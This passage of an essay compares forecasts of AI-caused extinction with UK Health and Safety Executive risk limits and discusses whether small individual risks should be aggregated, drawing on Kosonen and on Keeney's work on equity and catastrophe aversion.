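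Each person's yearly risk from AI is simply the yearly chance of extinction, with each estimate spread evenly as before.

| Extinction estimate | One person's yearly risk | Under HSE's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3% by 2100 (tournament's AI experts) | 1 in 2,500 | Unacceptable |
| 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 19,500 | Tolerable, on conditions |
| 0.01% (2100 assumed) | Up to 1.4 in a million | Just above broadly acceptable |
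| 0.0001% by 2030 | 1 in 4 million | Broadly acceptable |
| 0.00002% by 2070 | 1 in 220 million | Broadly acceptable |

An estimate of 0.74 per cent by 2100 would reach the upper limit of what HSE would tolerate from any source of risk, and the superforecasters' figure is about half that. For a risk to count as tolerable, HSE also expects a proper assessment based on the best available science, and regular reviews to see whether anyone could reduce the risk further. The forecasts of AI extinction hardly amount to such an assessment.

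HSE also acts on some risks that are low for each individual. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, half the yearly risk implied by LeCun's ceiling. Because of public concern, HSE took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks. It accepts that many low risks can add up to an unacceptable total, and that society may refuse a risk with extreme consequences "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised".

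HSE also says an industrial site should have no more than a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. For exactly 50 deaths, that is 0.01 expected deaths a year. Allowing the same expected toll for 8.3 billion deaths would mean a limit of 1 in 830 billion a year. The yearly chance implied by the 0.38 per cent estimate is about 43 million times that. HSE designed its limit for single industrial sites and warns that it may not suit other dangers, so the limit calculated here for extinction has no official standing. As with the rules on nuclear waste, the answer depends on whether a regulator looks at one person's risk or at everyone's. A British government taskforce has called for clearer rules on which nuclear risks are tolerable, according to Browne Jacobson's *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce report* (2025).

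### Refusing to add up small claims

A risk of 1.4 in a million is tiny for any one person, but across 8.3 billion people it comes to about 11,000 expected deaths a year. Kosonen gives the example of someone firing into the air to celebrate in a crowded area. If the bullet has a 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting each of 90,000 people, there is a 90 per cent chance that it hits someone. If we considered each person's risk separately and ignored it because it was so small, we would have to accept the shot for the sake of a few seconds' excitement.

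Some moral philosophers nevertheless refuse to add up small claims from different people. They think a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. On this view, a million mild headaches are not as bad as one death, because no single person suffers all the headaches. Likewise, no single person bears 11,000 expected deaths a year, and the strongest complaint anyone could make about AI at LeCun's ceiling is that it exposes them to a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. This view would give no reason to accept Kent's requirement that the expected toll be well below one death, because that toll is a sum of small risks to different people.

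Refusing to add up small chances across people does less to weaken the case for spending than it seems to, because each person's share of the cost is also small. The $2.0 billion committed to AI risk this year comes to about 24 cents for each person alive. At the US Department of Transportation's rate, avoiding a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million is worth about $19 to an American. If everyone alive shared the cost equally, each American would gain as long as the money removed about an eightieth of the risk. Adding up everyone's costs and benefits at the same rate gives the same answer.

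Refusing to add up small claims matters more when a few people bear most of the burden. Someone dying of a disease that faster AI progress would cure has a far stronger complaint against delay than anyone has against a risk of 1.4 in a million. A person who takes this view should therefore object more to a long pause than to safety research.

The answer also depends on whether a complaint is about the chance of dying or the death itself. In the crowd, someone will probably be shot, and that person's complaint will be as serious as a complaint can be. If the chance of extinction is 0.01 per cent, almost certainly nobody will have such a complaint, but there is a small chance that everyone will.

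### Everyone at once, or one at a time

One danger might kill 11,000 people every year, chosen at random from the whole world, while another has a 1-in-740,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each person faces the same risk from both, and a count of expected deaths that excludes future generations treats the two dangers as equally bad.

Ralph Keeney, a specialist in decision analysis, gave a reason to think the gamble is better. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), he showed that a preference for sharing risks evenly implies a willingness to gamble with the number of deaths. Two people are enough to see why. Let their independent risks of death be p and q, and let u(n) be the value of an outcome in which n of them die. The expected value is

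u(0) + (p + q)[u(1) − u(0)] + pq[u(0) + u(2) − 2u(1)].

Sharing the risk more evenly leaves p + q unchanged but makes pq larger. Anyone who thinks this is an improvement must therefore believe that u(0) + u(2) is greater than 2u(1), which means preferring an even chance of two deaths or none to one certain death. Someone who applied the same preference to the whole world would choose a small chance of extinction over 11,000 certain deaths a year.

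The conclusion follows only if the number of deaths is all that matters about an outcome, so that a preference for fairness has to take the form of a preference for gambling. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, separate fairness in the process that exposes people to risk from fairness in who eventually dies. Both imagined dangers expose everyone to the same risk, so the first kind of fairness does not favour either. Extinction is fairer only in the second sense, because it leaves no survivors, and that is not much of a reason to prefer it. Keeney's concern makes more sense for the projects he discusses in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, such as power plants, where a small group may bear the risk while others get the benefit. With AI, a similar unfairness could arise if everyone bore the risk but the gains went mostly to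 a few.

Many people instead think deaths are worse when they happen together in one disaster. Keeney showed that this aversion to catastrophe conflicts with a preference for spreading risk evenly. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports that when researchers tested the two attitudes, most people showed aversion to catastrophe. After scattered deaths, other people can look after the bereaved, finish the work of the dead and learn from what went wrong, but extinction would leave nobody to do this.

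But a person who dies loses the same life whether or not others die too. A government that pays extra to prevent large disasters will also save fewer people in expectation with the same budget. Some of the horror of extinction comes from the thought that nobody would live afterwards, so anyone who has already added future lives to the toll risks counting that loss twice.

Giving each death slightly more or less weight as the death toll rises has a large effect when billions of lives are at stake. Suppose the badness of n deaths is proportional to n^1.1 instead of n. Each death in an extinction then counts about ten times as much as a death on its own, and the 31.5 million expected deaths at an extinction estimate of 0.38 per cent are as bad as about 310 million separate deaths. With a power of 0.9, which fits Keeney's argument, they are only as bad as about 3.2 million. Each of these changes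 is about tenfold, smaller than the 38-fold difference between extinction estimates of 0.38 per cent and 0.01 per cent.
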